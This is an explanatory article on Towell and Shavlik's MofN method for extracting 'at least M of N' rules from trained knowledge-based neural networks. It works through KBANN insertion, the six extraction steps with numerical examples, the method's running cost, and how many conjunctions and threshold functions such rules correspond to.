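# M-of-N rule extraction: turning a trained network's weights into "at least M of these N" rules

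## Networks built from rules, and the problem of reading rules back out

MofN is a method for turning a trained neural network into a short list of if-then rules that a person can read. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first described it in 1991. An ordinary rule, called a conjunction, requires all its conditions to hold, whereas an M-of-N rule requires at least M of its N conditions, as in "if at least 2 of A, C and F are true, then Z". Each listed condition, or the negation of one, is called an antecedent.

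A network stores what it has learned as connection weights, often thousands of them, and no single weight explains a decision. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared this to Fermat's last theorem, for which Fermat claimed a wonderful proof but didn't write it down. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, gave three practical reasons to extract rules: they might reveal a scientific finding, explain the system's later decisions, or let another program, such as a planner, use the learned knowledge.

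The method was called NofM in 1991, when Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) applied it in a workshop paper, *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, and Towell and Shavlik presented it at that year's NIPS conference in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. The fullest early treatment of the whole system is Towell's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), which the department also issued as a technical report, cited as Towell (1992). The journal *Machine Learning* received the long article in September 1991, accepted it the following May and printed it in 1993, with the method renamed MofN. In the conference paper, N is the number of antecedents required and M is the length of the list, and the article reverses these meanings.

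### Three stages

Extraction is the last of three steps. In the first, insertion, a program translates experts' existing rules into a neural network. These rules, which the papers call a domain theory, may be incomplete and partly wrong. Training then adjusts the network on examples whose correct answers are known. Extraction turns the adjusted network back into rules, which should be a corrected version of the originals.

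Other programs of the time edited the rules directly. Towell and Shavlik justified using a network instead by arguing that weights can change in very small steps, while adding or deleting an antecedent is a large change. A network might therefore fit the examples more closely than a rule editor could. But this improvement is of little use to an expert who wanted better rules unless the trained weights can be turned back into rules.

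### What a unit computes

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies the signal on each incoming link by the weight of that link and adds up the products:

net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the activation of the first sending unit, w₁ is the weight on its link, and so on. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then turns the sum into the unit's own activation:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

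The bias is a threshold that the sum must exceed. (These papers subtract the bias, while many later texts add it, which reverses its sign.) A sum equal to the bias gives an activation of 0.5. A sum 2 above the bias gives 0.88, and 5 above gives 0.993. Sums 2 and 5 below the bias give 0.12 and 0.007.

So the activation changes a good deal in a narrow band around the bias and hardly at all outside it. If every input the unit receives falls outside that band, its activation is always close to 0 or 1, and we can treat the curve as a step and the unit as a statement that is either true or false. If the sending units are also fully on or off, each link delivers its whole weight or nothing. We can then read the unit by calculating which combinations of links push the sum past the bias, whatever the remaining links carry.

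The signs of the weights narrow the search for rules. Because activations are never negative, a link with a positive weight can only help activate the unit, so it can appear in a rule only as a plain antecedent. A link with a negative weight can only hinder activation, so it can appear only as a negated antecedent.

### From rules to a network

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) is the program that inserts the rules into the network. Its first applications predate MofN, and Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) used it to refine starting rules in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. KBANN turns each final conclusion in the starting rules into an output unit, each intermediate conclusion into a hidden unit, and the basic facts into input units. It places a heavily weighted link wherever a rule makes one thing depend on another.

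In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik assign a weight of ω to each antecedent that must be true and −ω to each that must be false. They set the bias to (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of antecedents that must be true. They usually set ω to 4, a value they found by trial.

Their worked example is the rule "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false". P is 3, so the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10. When all four conditions hold, the net input is 12, which is 2 above the bias, and A's activation is 0.88. If C is false and the other conditions hold, the net input drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12. The same happens if E is true and B, C and D are true. Any single failed condition lowers the net input by 4, from 2 above the bias to 2 below it.

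When several rules share a conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit. Suppose Y follows from facts 1, 2 and 3 together, or from facts 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven facts were linked directly to Y, an unwanted mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 could also activate it. KBANN instead links the two rules' hidden units to Y and sets Y's bias to ½ω, so that either unit is enough to activate Y.

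At this point the network gives the same answers as the starting rules, mistakes included. To allow corrections, KBANN adds input units for features missing from the rules that an expert considers relevant, puts zero-weight links between neighbouring layers wherever the rules supplied none, and shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. A user can also ask for extra hidden units. Depending on the examples, training can strengthen a light link or push a heavy one toward zero. Mooney and Shavlik (2021) point out in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that pushing a heavy link toward zero essentially removes an antecedent.

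Towell and Shavlik trained the network with backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce error, but they replaced the usual squared-error measure with cross-entropy because it better corrects units whose outputs are wrong but close to 0 or 1. A network built from rules starts with outputs near these extremes, and backpropagation with squared error barely changes such units even when they are wrong.

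The result is a knowledge-based network, which is easier to read than an ordinary one mainly because its hidden units have names. When a network starts from random weights, nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit will represent. Saito and Nakano, who extracted rules from a diagnostic network in 1988, had no names for their hidden units, so they wrote rules that ran directly from inputs to outputs. In contrast, a KBANN network for recognising promoters, the short stretches of DNA that precede genes, has a hidden unit called "minus-35", after a region named in the starting rules. An extracted rule can define minus-35, and the rule for promoters can then use it as a single antecedent. An expert can compare the new definition with the one in the starting rules.

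A second advantage is less obvious but more important for MofN. The heavy links all start with weights of ω or −ω and the added links with weights near zero, and after training the weights still tend to lie in loose clusters, which MofN depends on.

### Two assumptions

MofN assumes that every unit in the trained network is nearly on or nearly off. It also assumes that each unit keeps roughly the same meaning through training, so the unit called minus-35 still detects the minus-35 region.

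Towell and Shavlik did not consider the on-or-off assumption very restrictive, because a small change to the logistic function can enforce it. Multiplying the distance from the bias by 5 before applying the function raises the output for a sum 2 above the bias from 0.88 to 0.99995. This also changes what the network computes, because a unit that used to output 0.6 now outputs about 0.88 and passes that to the units above it. How much this matters depends on how many units have intermediate activations. Towell and colleagues reported that units that come from starting rules seldom do, but in the same 1991 experiments they added hidden units with no rule behind them, and these were less reliably on or off. They sometimes had to steepen the curve for the added units gradually during training.

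The assumption about meaning is harder to guarantee, and Towell and Shavlik became slightly less confident in it over time. In the conference paper, they wrote that examining trained networks confirmed both assumptions. In the journal article, they reported that meanings are usually quite stable, but added that work by Sutton in 1986 suggests this may not hold in general. The article also lists as a limitation that if the starting rules lack a concept the task requires, training adapts existing units to compensate, and their meanings can change substantially. They wrote that the system should at least flag such rules for review, which it did not yet do. They had also tried penalizing weights for moving away from their initial values, which makes the trained network easier to interpret, but they left this penalty out of the experiments in the main KBANN paper.

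Testing the extracted rules' accuracy can reveal a failure of only one of the two assumptions. If units are not really on or off, the rules may give wrong answers, which a test will show. But if a unit has changed its meaning, the rules can reproduce the network perfectly and still mislead, because the label on a rule no longer describes what the rule detects.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how often the rules, or the network, give the correct answer. Fidelity is how often the rules give the same answer as the network they came from, right or wrong.

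Accuracy and fidelity can differ, although high accuracy in both the network and the rules forces some agreement between them. Suppose the network and the rules each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 of 100 DNA sequences. If the rules fail on the same ten sequences as the network, fidelity is 100 percent. If they fail on ten others, the rules and the network disagree on 20 sequences and fidelity is 80 percent. Either set of rules would serve equally well as a readable classifier, but the second can't explain why the network got sequence 7 wrong, because it gets that sequence right.

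Towell and Shavlik cared about both uses. In the 1991 conference paper they judged extracted rules by accuracy and readability, and their main result, that the rules closely match the network's accuracy, concerns only accuracy. They added figures for fidelity in the 1993 article because, they argued, fidelity matters when the rules are meant to explain the network or transfer its knowledge.

Some disagreement between the extracted rules and the network is unavoidable because a trained unit has many low-weight links. Each is too weak to include in a rule, but together they can push the unit's summed input across its threshold. The rules may therefore reject cases that the network accepts, or accept cases that it rejects. Towell and Shavlik conceded that there is no way to limit what kinds of differences arise, short of copying a unit with all its links.

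### Subset search, and what its output had in common

The most direct way to read rules from a unit is to try every combination of its links. This approach is called subset search, and Saito and Nakano published a version in 1988, followed by Fu in 1991. It first checks whether any single link guarantees that the sum exceeds the bias, then checks pairs, triples, and larger sets. Each sufficient set becomes a conjunction. Finally, it deletes any rule that a more general rule covers.

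With unlimited time, this search would reproduce the behaviour of every on-or-off unit exactly. But a unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets of links, or about a thousand for 10 links and a billion for 30, so every working version limits the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Such a limit also rules out tasks that need long rules. Towell and Shavlik calculated that the lowest safe limit for one of the DNA problems could mean considering more than 100,000 sets.

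Their own version limits the number of rules instead. For each unit, it looks for a fixed number of sets of positive links whose total weight exceeds the bias. For each of these sets, it then looks for sets of negative links strong enough to switch the unit off again. It produced roughly 300 rules on each DNA task. They described it as a straw man for MofN to beat, but noted that subset methods were the best then in print. Because the later comparisons use this version, they do not directly test Saito and Nakano's method or Fu's.

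The length of the output was only part of the trouble. Many of the rules said nearly the same thing, as a small example in the 1993 article makes plain. Unit A has links from B, C and D with equal weights, and a link from E with the same weight made negative. Subset search finds five conjunctions and discards one as redundant, which leaves these four:

- B, C and D
- B, C and not E
- B, D and not E
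- C, D and not E

All four rules are correct, but a reader could miss that they are the four ways of choosing three antecedents from a list of four. A single rule can replace them: A is true if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} are true.

The KBANN unit worked out earlier has the same pattern of weights, 4, 4, 4 and −4, and with a bias of 10 it required all four conditions. With the same weights and a bias of 6, it requires any three, and with a bias of 2, any two. When the weights are equal in size, only the number of true antecedents matters, and the bias sets how many are required.

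Towell and Shavlik kept finding this pattern in the output of subset search. They also knew of experiments, published by Fisher and McKusick in 1989, in which networks learned M-of-N concepts well. So instead of searching for individual sets of links, they designed MofN to look for groups of links with similar weights and treat the links in each group as interchangeable.

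## The six steps of the method, worked on small units

MofN starts from a trained network and turns it into rules in six steps, which Towell and Shavlik list as follows:

1. For each hidden and output unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Eliminate the groups that don't significantly affect whether the unit is active.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
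5. Write each unit as a single rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without the weights and the threshold.

Towell and Shavlik's standard illustration is a unit, Z, with a bias of 10.9 and links from seven inputs, A to G. In their 1991 figure, the links from A, C and F have large weights (one of 6.2 and two of 6.0), and the links from B, D, E and G have small ones (two of 1.2 and two of 1.0). The six steps turn this unit into the rule "if at least 2 of A, C and F are true, then Z".

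### Grouping and averaging the weights

An M-of-N rule needs exactly equal weights, but training leaves them only loosely clustered, so the program has to make them equal. It starts with each link in its own group, joins the two closest groups, and repeats until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. In Z, the links with identical weights join first. The pair at 1.0 then joins the pair at 1.2, and the pair at 6.0 joins the link at 6.2. The two remaining groups are nearly 5 apart, so the joining stops.

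The procedure comes from a 1975 textbook by John Hartigan. The user can change the limit of 0.25, which affects the number of groups but doesn't set it directly. With a limit of 0.15, Z would end up with four groups instead of two. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky published a related method in 1991 that fixes the number of groups by assuming one with a large positive weight and another with a weight of zero. Towell and Shavlik thought this assumption was useful on some problems, because it narrows the search, but possibly too restrictive on real ones.

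Towell and colleagues don't define the distance between groups that have several members, and the choice of definition can change the grouping. Their 1991 workshop paper shows a unit in which weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1 form one group. If distance means the gap between the nearest members, a limit of 0.25 produces that group, because no gap is wider than 0.2. If it means the gap between averages, 3.1 is left out, because once 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5 have joined, their average is about 3.37, which is 0.27 away. The drawback of using the nearest members is that a long run of weights at intervals of 0.2 would merge into one group, however far apart its ends were.

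Towell and Shavlik also tried to make the weights easier to interpret by multiplying every weight by 0.99999 after each training example. This is a form of weight decay, which lets unused weights shrink toward zero. The decay is slow. After the maximum of 500 passes through 100 training examples, a weight that received no other updates would still have about 61 percent of its starting value.

The second step gives the three large links in Z a weight of 6.1 and the four small ones a weight of 1.1. Averaging preserves each group's total, so the unit's sum stays the same when all or none of each group's inputs are on. When only some are on, the sum can change slightly, but this can affect the unit's answer only if the sum is close to the bias. With the original weights, one large link and all four small ones add up to at most 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6, while two large links add up to at least 12.0. After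 averaging, these totals are 10.5 and 12.2. The bias of 10.9 lies between them in both cases, so averaging doesn't change Z's answer for any of the 128 possible inputs.

Averaging does change the behavior of the unit in the workshop paper. Its bias is 10, and the three heaviest of the four links in the group described above add up to 10.1, which is enough to activate it. After averaging, any three of the four add up to less than 10, which is not enough.

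### The exact test for eliminating a group

Most trained units have some groups that contribute little, usually because they have low weights and few members. The third step uses two tests to remove these groups. The first test is exact, at least for units that are fully on or off.

A group of n links with weight w can add anything from 0 to nw to the unit's sum. For a group with positive weights, this contribution can change the unit's answer only if the other groups can produce some sum S for which

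S ≤ bias < S + nw

If no such S exists, the program drops the group. A group with negative weights matters if some S exceeds the bias but S + nw does not. The program only needs to compare the group fully off with the group fully on, because any partial contribution falls between the two.

To test the small group in Z, the program needs only the four sums that A, C and F can produce:

| How many of A, C and F are true | Sum with B, D, E and G all false | Sum with B, D, E and G all true |
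|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

The bias of 10.9 is between 10.5 and 12.2, so Z is off when at most one of A, C and F is true and on when two or three are true, regardless of the small links. The program therefore drops B, D, E and G. Shavlik gave the same case analysis in 1992 for a version of the unit with a bias of 11. The analysis holds for any bias from 10.5 up to, but not including, 12.2.

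With a bias of 10.4, the small group would have stayed. One large link alone carries 6.1, which is too little, but one large link and all four small ones carry 10.5, which is just enough. Z would then need two rules:

- at least 2 of {A, C, F}
- at least 1 of {A, C, F}, and all of B, D, E and G

The second rule adds only three of the 128 possible inputs, one for each of A, C and F. The exact test keeps four links to cover those three inputs, even if they never occur.

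Towell and Shavlik note that this test is very similar to subset search but takes much less computation, because links in a group are interchangeable and the program only has to track how many are on. For example, if a unit has 30 links in three groups of ten, testing one group requires checking 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of counts for the other two. Treating those 20 links individually would require checking more than a million combinations.

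The test ignores differences in activation that don't cross the bias. With the ordinary logistic curve, Z's activation is 0.008 when one large input is on alone and 0.40 when all four small inputs are on too. The test counts both values as off, but a link of weight 4 would carry about 0.03 to another unit in the first case and 1.6 in the second. So the test is fully safe only if the curve is steep enough to remove such intermediate values.

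### The heuristic test

In the conference paper, Towell and Shavlik wrote that the decision to drop a group more often depends on a heuristic. One reason may be that, as in the version of Z with a bias of 10.4, a light group can often change whether the sum exceeds the bias for some possible combination of inputs. The exact test will keep such a group even if that combination never arises.

The heuristic test uses the training examples instead. The program runs each example through the network with its averaged weights and, at each unit, sets the input from one group at a time to zero. If this switches the unit on or off, the program marks the group as necessary. After the last example, it eliminates every unmarked group. With the bias at 10.4, the program would keep Z's small group only if some training example had exactly one of A, C and F on together with all of B, D, E and G.

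The heuristic test also ignores combinations that can't occur. In the DNA problems, each position in a sequence has four input units, one for each nucleotide, and only one of the four is ever on. The exact test, as Towell and Shavlik describe it, works out the reachable sums from the link weights, so it could keep a group because of a sum that requires two different nucleotides at the same position. The heuristic test would never keep a group for that reason, because no training example contains such a combination. But it can't distinguish an impossible combination from a rare one that is missing from the training set. In the second case, the rules may give the wrong answer for an input that the network handles correctly.

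The two papers describe slightly different versions of the test. In the conference paper, a group can be removed if every example is still classified correctly without it. The article also mentions correct classification, but its procedure checks for a change in the unit that receives the group's input. The difference matters for hidden units. Removing a group might switch off a unit such as minus-35 for some example without changing the network's final answer. The conference paper's criterion would allow that removal, while the article's procedure would keep the group, so the extracted definition of minus-35 would remain closer to what the trained unit computes.

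The program checks groups one at a time, so it can also eliminate two groups when the unit can lose either one but not both. Suppose a unit has a bias of 10 and an example gives it a sum of 11.7, with 1.5 coming from one light group and 1.2 from another. The sum is 10.2 without the first group and 10.5 without the second. The unit stays on either way, so this example marks neither group. If no other example marks them, the program eliminates both, the sum falls to 9.0, and the unit switches off.

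The exact test can't fail in this way. It eliminates a group only if that group makes no difference to the unit's output, whatever the other groups contribute, even if they contribute nothing. The program can therefore remove several such groups without changing any of the unit's outputs.

### Retraining the biases

Lowering the bias from 10 to 8.5 would switch the unit in the last example back on. The fourth step adjusts biases in this way throughout the network. Towell and Shavlik thought this was necessary because grouping, averaging and elimination can change when a unit is active, and the network may then make significantly more errors than it did after training.

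The program freezes the weights to keep the groups intact and uses backpropagation to retrain only the biases. It also steepens the logistic curve, multiplying the distance from the bias by 5 or more, so that units are closer to fully on or off and the network behaves much more like the rules that will replace it. When two of A, C and F are on, Z's sum is 12.2, which is 1.3 above its bias. The ordinary curve gives an activation of 0.79, and a curve five times as steep gives 0.998. A true step would be closer still to the rules, but backpropagation couldn't use it, because a step is flat everywhere except at the jump, and a flat curve doesn't indicate which way to move the bias. The program retrains toward the correct answers for the examples, which are not always what the original network gave.

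When a unit has only one group left, with weight w, M (the number of antecedents that must be true) is the smallest whole number greater than bias/w. For Z, 10.9/6.1 is about 1.8, so M is 2. Any bias from 6.1 up to, but not including, 12.2 gives the same rule, so retraining either leaves the rule unchanged or changes M by a whole number. Towell and Shavlik point out that Z doesn't need the retraining step, since the earlier steps haven't significantly changed how it behaves.

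### Writing the rule

The fifth step copies each unit's remaining weights and its bias into a rule. For Z, the result is:

Z is true if 10.9 < 6.1 × (number true among A, C, F)

The resulting rule matches the unit exactly if the unit's inputs and output are fully on or off. Any other differences from the trained network come from the earlier steps. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, describes the method as producing about one rule per unit.

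According to Towell's thesis, extraction reduces the number of hidden units, weighted links and different weights. The last two reductions come directly from elimination and averaging. Hidden units can disappear too, because a unit needs no rule once all its outgoing links are gone.

Hidden units that didn't come from starting rules need preparation before this step. In the workshop paper, Towell and colleagues added such units with weights and biases near zero, so training could make a unit detect either a feature or its absence. The extracted rules then contained many unnecessary double negatives. Suppose an added unit H has a bias of −3 and links of −5 from two inputs, p and q. H is on only when both inputs are off. If H has a link of −6 to an output Y, the rules make Y more likely when H is false, and make H false when p or q is true.

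Towell and colleagues removed the double negatives by inverting every added unit that had a negative bias. They reversed the signs of the unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing links, then corrected the biases of the units above it. In the example, H becomes a unit with a bias of 3 and links of 5 from p and q, so it is on when either input is on. Its link to Y becomes 6. Y used to lose 6 when the original H was on and now gains 6 when the inverted H is on, so Y's bias must rise by 6 to keep its behaviour the same.

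### Removing the weights

Readers still have to do arithmetic to apply a rule with weights. In the sixth step, the program looks for combinations of true antecedents that exceed the threshold and writes each one without weights on individual antecedents. Z has only one group, so this search is simple. Two true antecedents give 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, and one gives 6.1, which does not, so the rule is "at least 2 of {A, C, F}".

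Units with two groups take more work. The article gives this example:

A is true if 10.0 < 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z)

The letters have nothing to do with the earlier unit. The possible sums, up to two true antecedents from the first group, are:

| True among B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One of X, Y, Z | Two of X, Y, Z | All of X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
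| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

In each row, only the first sum above 10.0 matters, because the sums to its right come from adding antecedents that the unit doesn't need. With none of B, C, D and E true, it takes all of X, Y and Z to reach 10.5. With one true, two of X, Y and Z bring the sum to 12.1. With two true, the sum is already 10.2, and larger numbers only raise it further. The weighted rule therefore becomes three simpler ones:

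- A is true if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} are true.
- A is true if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} are true.
- A is true if X, Y and Z are all true.

Unlike Z's rule, these rules are sensitive to the threshold. If retraining had left the bias at 10.3 instead of 10.0, two antecedents from the first group would no longer be enough without a third from the same group or one of X, Y and Z.

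Each simplified rule is easier to read than the original, but there are more of them. Towell and Shavlik's program therefore leaves a weighted rule as it is if removing the weights would take more than five rules. The version in their 1991 conference paper had a stricter limit and left a rule in weighted form whenever the scan of several groups returned more than one combination.

The limit can leave weights in a rule that has a very short equivalent. For example, a unit might have a bias of 11.6 and twelve links, six of weight 2.0 and six of weight 2.3. The two groups are 0.3 apart, so they don't join. The scan finds seven combinations, from six links in the first group and none in the second to none in the first and six in the second. Seven is over the limit of five, so the weights stay. But the weights of any six links add up to at least 12.0, and those of any five to at most 11.5, so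 the unit is equivalent to "at least 6 of the 12". With a slightly higher limit for joining groups, the method would have found that rule.

Something similar happens with positive and negative weights of the same size. Take the unit from the previous section with weights of 4 from B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a bias of 6. It is equivalent to "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". But its weights form two groups, so its weighted rule is:

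A is true if 6 < 4 × (number true among B, C, D) − 4 × (number true among E)

A scan of this rule gives two results, "B, C and D" and "at least 2 of {B, C, D}, and not E". To get the single M-of-N rule, we must replace E with its negation. Subtracting 4 when E is true is the same as always subtracting 4 and adding it back when E is false. Moving the constant to the other side raises the threshold from 6 to 10, giving 10 < 4 × (number true among B, C, D, not E). The six steps don't include this rearrangement, and one of the promoter rules in the article keeps groups with weights of 3.0 and −3.0 as separate terms.

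### Running cost

Let u be the number of units, l the average number of links into each, and n the number of training examples. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the time for grouping grows in proportion to u × l², and the time for elimination in proportion to n × u × l. The time for every other step except bias retraining grows in proportion to u × l. If the number of links per unit doubles, grouping takes four times as long and elimination twice as long.

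Towell and Shavlik call the method as a whole "approximately cubic" in the number of links per unit, although none of these terms is cubic. The cubic estimate comes from bias retraining, whose running time they couldn't analyse precisely because it uses backpropagation. Judd had proved in 1988 that training is NP-complete even for some simple classes of network, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast in every case. For practical purposes, they relied on Geoffrey Hinton's 1989 estimate that backpropagation usually takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Hinton reasoned that the work per example, the number of examples needed and the number of weight updates each grow roughly in proportion to the size of the network.

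That estimate is for training a whole network, and retraining only the biases is much easier. The weights stay fixed, and elimination has usually cut the number of links by more than a factor of ten. If the cubic estimate applied to the smaller network, a tenfold reduction in links would make training about a thousand times faster. Towell and Shavlik say only that the step takes a reasonably short time.

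Their estimate for elimination, n × u × l, fits the heuristic test, which checks each group of each unit on each example. The number of combinations the exact test must check depends on how well the weights cluster. For the unit with 30 links in three groups of ten, it checks 121 combinations for each group. But if all 30 weights were more than 0.25 apart, every link would be its own group, and testing just one could require checking more than 500 million combinations of the others. The comparison with subset search, which takes exponential time, therefore assumes that the weights fall into a few groups. Shavlik also gives this assumption as the reason the method works well only on knowledge-based networks. The heuristic test avoids this problem by checking only the combinations that appear in the training examples.

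## Why one M-of-N rule replaces many conjunctions, and what equal weights cannot express

The rule that MofN extracts from Z, "at least 2 of {A, C, F}", is equivalent to three conjunctions: "A and C", "A and F", and "C and F". Any M-of-N rule expands in this way, because it is true exactly when some M of its antecedents are all true. The expansion needs one conjunction for each way of choosing M antecedents from N, and the number of ways is

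C(N, M) = N! / (M! × (N − M)!)

A 2-of-3 rule replaces 3 conjunctions, a 3-of-7 rule replaces 35, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252. Those 252 conjunctions have five antecedents each, or 1,260 in total, while the 5-of-10 rule has ten.

Any list of conjunctions equivalent to the 5-of-10 rule needs at least 252 of them, because each set of five antecedents needs its own. Suppose exactly five of the ten antecedents are true. The rule is then true, so at least one conjunction on the list must be true. That conjunction must include all five true antecedents. If it left one out, it would still be true after that antecedent became false, when only four remained true.

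### Where the saving is largest

For a list of ten antecedents, the length of the expansion depends on M as follows:

| M | Conjunctions | Antecedents in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 |
| 5 | 252 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 8 | 45 | 360 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

An M-of-N rule replaces the most conjunctions when M is half of N. When M equals N, the rule is already a single conjunction, so it saves nothing. When M is 1, it replaces N single-antecedent rules with one rule, but the total number of antecedents stays the same. The maximum number of conjunctions replaced rises quickly with N. For example, a 10-of-20 rule replaces 184,756 conjunctions.

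The saving is smaller for the unit with two weight groups from the previous section. MofN simplifies the unit's weighted rule to three rules, which expand into 6, 12 and 1 conjunctions, or 19 in total. The 19 conjunctions have 51 antecedents, the three rules have 14, and the weighted rule has seven, plus two weights and a threshold.

These counts apply only if the alternative is a flat list of rules. With intermediate conclusions, we need far fewer rules. For a 5-of-10 concept, we could define "at least 1 of the first 2", "at least 2 of the first 3" and so on, building each definition from earlier ones. This takes 55 rules with 79 antecedents in total, but it also adds 29 intermediate conclusions, such as "at least 3 of the first 7", that mean nothing to a biologist.

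Whether an M-of-N rule is short depends on how its length is counted. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, base their measure of a rule's complexity on the length of its expansion, M × C(N, M), so a 5-of-10 rule is as complex as the 1,260 antecedents it replaces. Towell and Shavlik would count one rule with ten antecedents. Their count fits the work of applying the rule, since a reader only has to check ten conditions and count the true ones. The longer count is better suited to explaining why the rule was true in a particular case. If seven of the ten antecedents are true, then 21 of the conjunctions are true, and no single antecedent was necessary.

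The expansion also explains a pattern in the output of subset search. Towell and Shavlik printed an abbreviated set of its rules for promoters. Three of them define minus-35 by requiring two out of three intermediate concepts, which is a 2-of-3 rule written out in full. The rules for minus-10, another region named in the starting rules, come close to a 3-of-7 concept, which needs 35 conjunctions, but the printed set has only twelve. A program that limits the number of rules per unit has to leave out part of any concept that needs so many conjunctions.

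### Why networks tend towards M-of-N concepts

Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that every M-of-N rule is a simple unit whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose threshold is M. Changing M means changing only the bias. For example, KBANN translates a conjunction of ten antecedents into a unit with ten weights of 4 and a bias of 38. If training lowers the bias to 18 and leaves the weights alone, any five true antecedents are enough to activate the unit.

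A program that edits conjunctions would have to replace one rule with 252 to make the same change. *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules* (Baffes and Mooney, 1993) describes this problem in EITHER, a program from Mooney's group that corrects rules directly. On the promoter task, EITHER tries to build a separate rule for each acceptable combination by deleting different antecedents from the starting rules. The rules it finds don't generalize well because it would need so many of them to describe the concept accurately.

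Backpropagation also has some tendency to keep equal weights equal. It changes each weight in proportion to the sending unit's activation times an error signal shared by all links into the receiving unit. On any one example, every link whose input is fully on changes by the same amount, and links whose inputs are off don't change. Weights that KBANN sets equal therefore drift apart only because their inputs are on in different examples. This happens often in DNA data, so training leaves only loose clusters.

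A network can easily represent an M-of-N concept, but whether that form is appropriate depends on the problem. Towell and Shavlik argue that it suits promoters because a protein can bond to the DNA at several sites, and the promoter works if enough of those bonds form. They also report that three of the nucleotides in the minus-10 region each appear in about 85 percent of promoters. If the three varied independently, a conjunction of all three would match only 61 percent of promoters, while a 2-of-3 rule would match 94 percent. The 2-of-3 rule would also match more sequences that aren't promoters, so a useful definition needs more nucleotides or a second region.

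Two early experiments encouraged Towell and Shavlik to look for M-of-N rules. In one of them, reported in *An Empirical Comparison of ID3 and Back-Propagation*, Fisher and McKusick (1989) compared a neural network with ID3, a program that learns decision trees, and found clear differences in performance across several domains. Decision trees are poorly suited to M-of-N concepts because a tree that tests one antecedent at a time needs 462 leaves to represent a 5-of-10 concept exactly.

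In the other experiment, described in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*, Murphy and Pazzani (1991) added M-of-N conditions to the tests a decision tree can use at its branching points. Their program, ID2-of-3, had higher average accuracy than ID3 on 12 of the 13 datasets in UC Irvine's *ID2-of-3 Results*, a slide that summarizes 50 trials per dataset. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 79.7 percent on promoters and from 85.5 to 94.6 percent on tic-tac-toe positions, but fell from 63.4 to 62.4 percent on a liver dataset. These results support the idea that M-of-N conditions suit many problems, but because no network was involved, they are not evidence that a trained network will contain such conditions.

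### Shorter rules, but no new functions

Sets of M-of-N rules and sets of conjunctions can express the same concepts. Every M-of-N rule can be expanded into conjunctions, and a conjunction is already an M-of-N rule with M equal to N. A list of alternatives is an M-of-N rule with M equal to 1. Some concepts need more than one M-of-N condition. For example, "exactly two of six", the concept in the second MONK's problem, combines "at least 2" with "not at least 3".

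Towell and Shavlik used this equivalence to reject the explanation that their extracted rules were accurate because MofN's rule language is more expressive than that of programs that edit rules directly. They suggested instead that each problem may have a natural language, in which its solution is shortest, and that a learning program does better when its language is close to that one. Under this explanation, a program restricted to conjunctions could in principle produce the 252 rules for a 5-of-10 concept but is unlikely to find them all from a limited number of examples.

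### How few functions a single rule covers

A single unit is more flexible than a single M-of-N rule. When its inputs and output are fully on or off, a unit computes a threshold function, which Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, defines as one that is true when a weighted sum of 0/1 inputs reaches a fixed threshold. (MofN requires the sum to exceed the bias, but this gives the same set of functions, because a slightly different bias has the same effect.)

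To count the single M-of-N rules on n inputs, choose k of the inputs to list, decide whether each appears as it is or negated, and choose M from 1 to k. This gives k × 2ᵏ rules for each set of k inputs. We should also include the two constants, "always true" and "never true", since a unit can compute both. The total is

2 + 2n × 3ⁿ⁻¹

This count includes each function only once, because the function determines which inputs matter, which of them are negated, and how many must be true. The numbers of threshold functions in the table come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

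| Inputs | Single M-of-N rules | Threshold functions | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 3 | 56 | 104 | 54% |
| 4 | 218 | 1,882 | 12% |
| 5 | 812 | 94,572 | 0.9% |

For nine inputs, there are 118,100 single M-of-N rules and about 144 quadrillion threshold functions.

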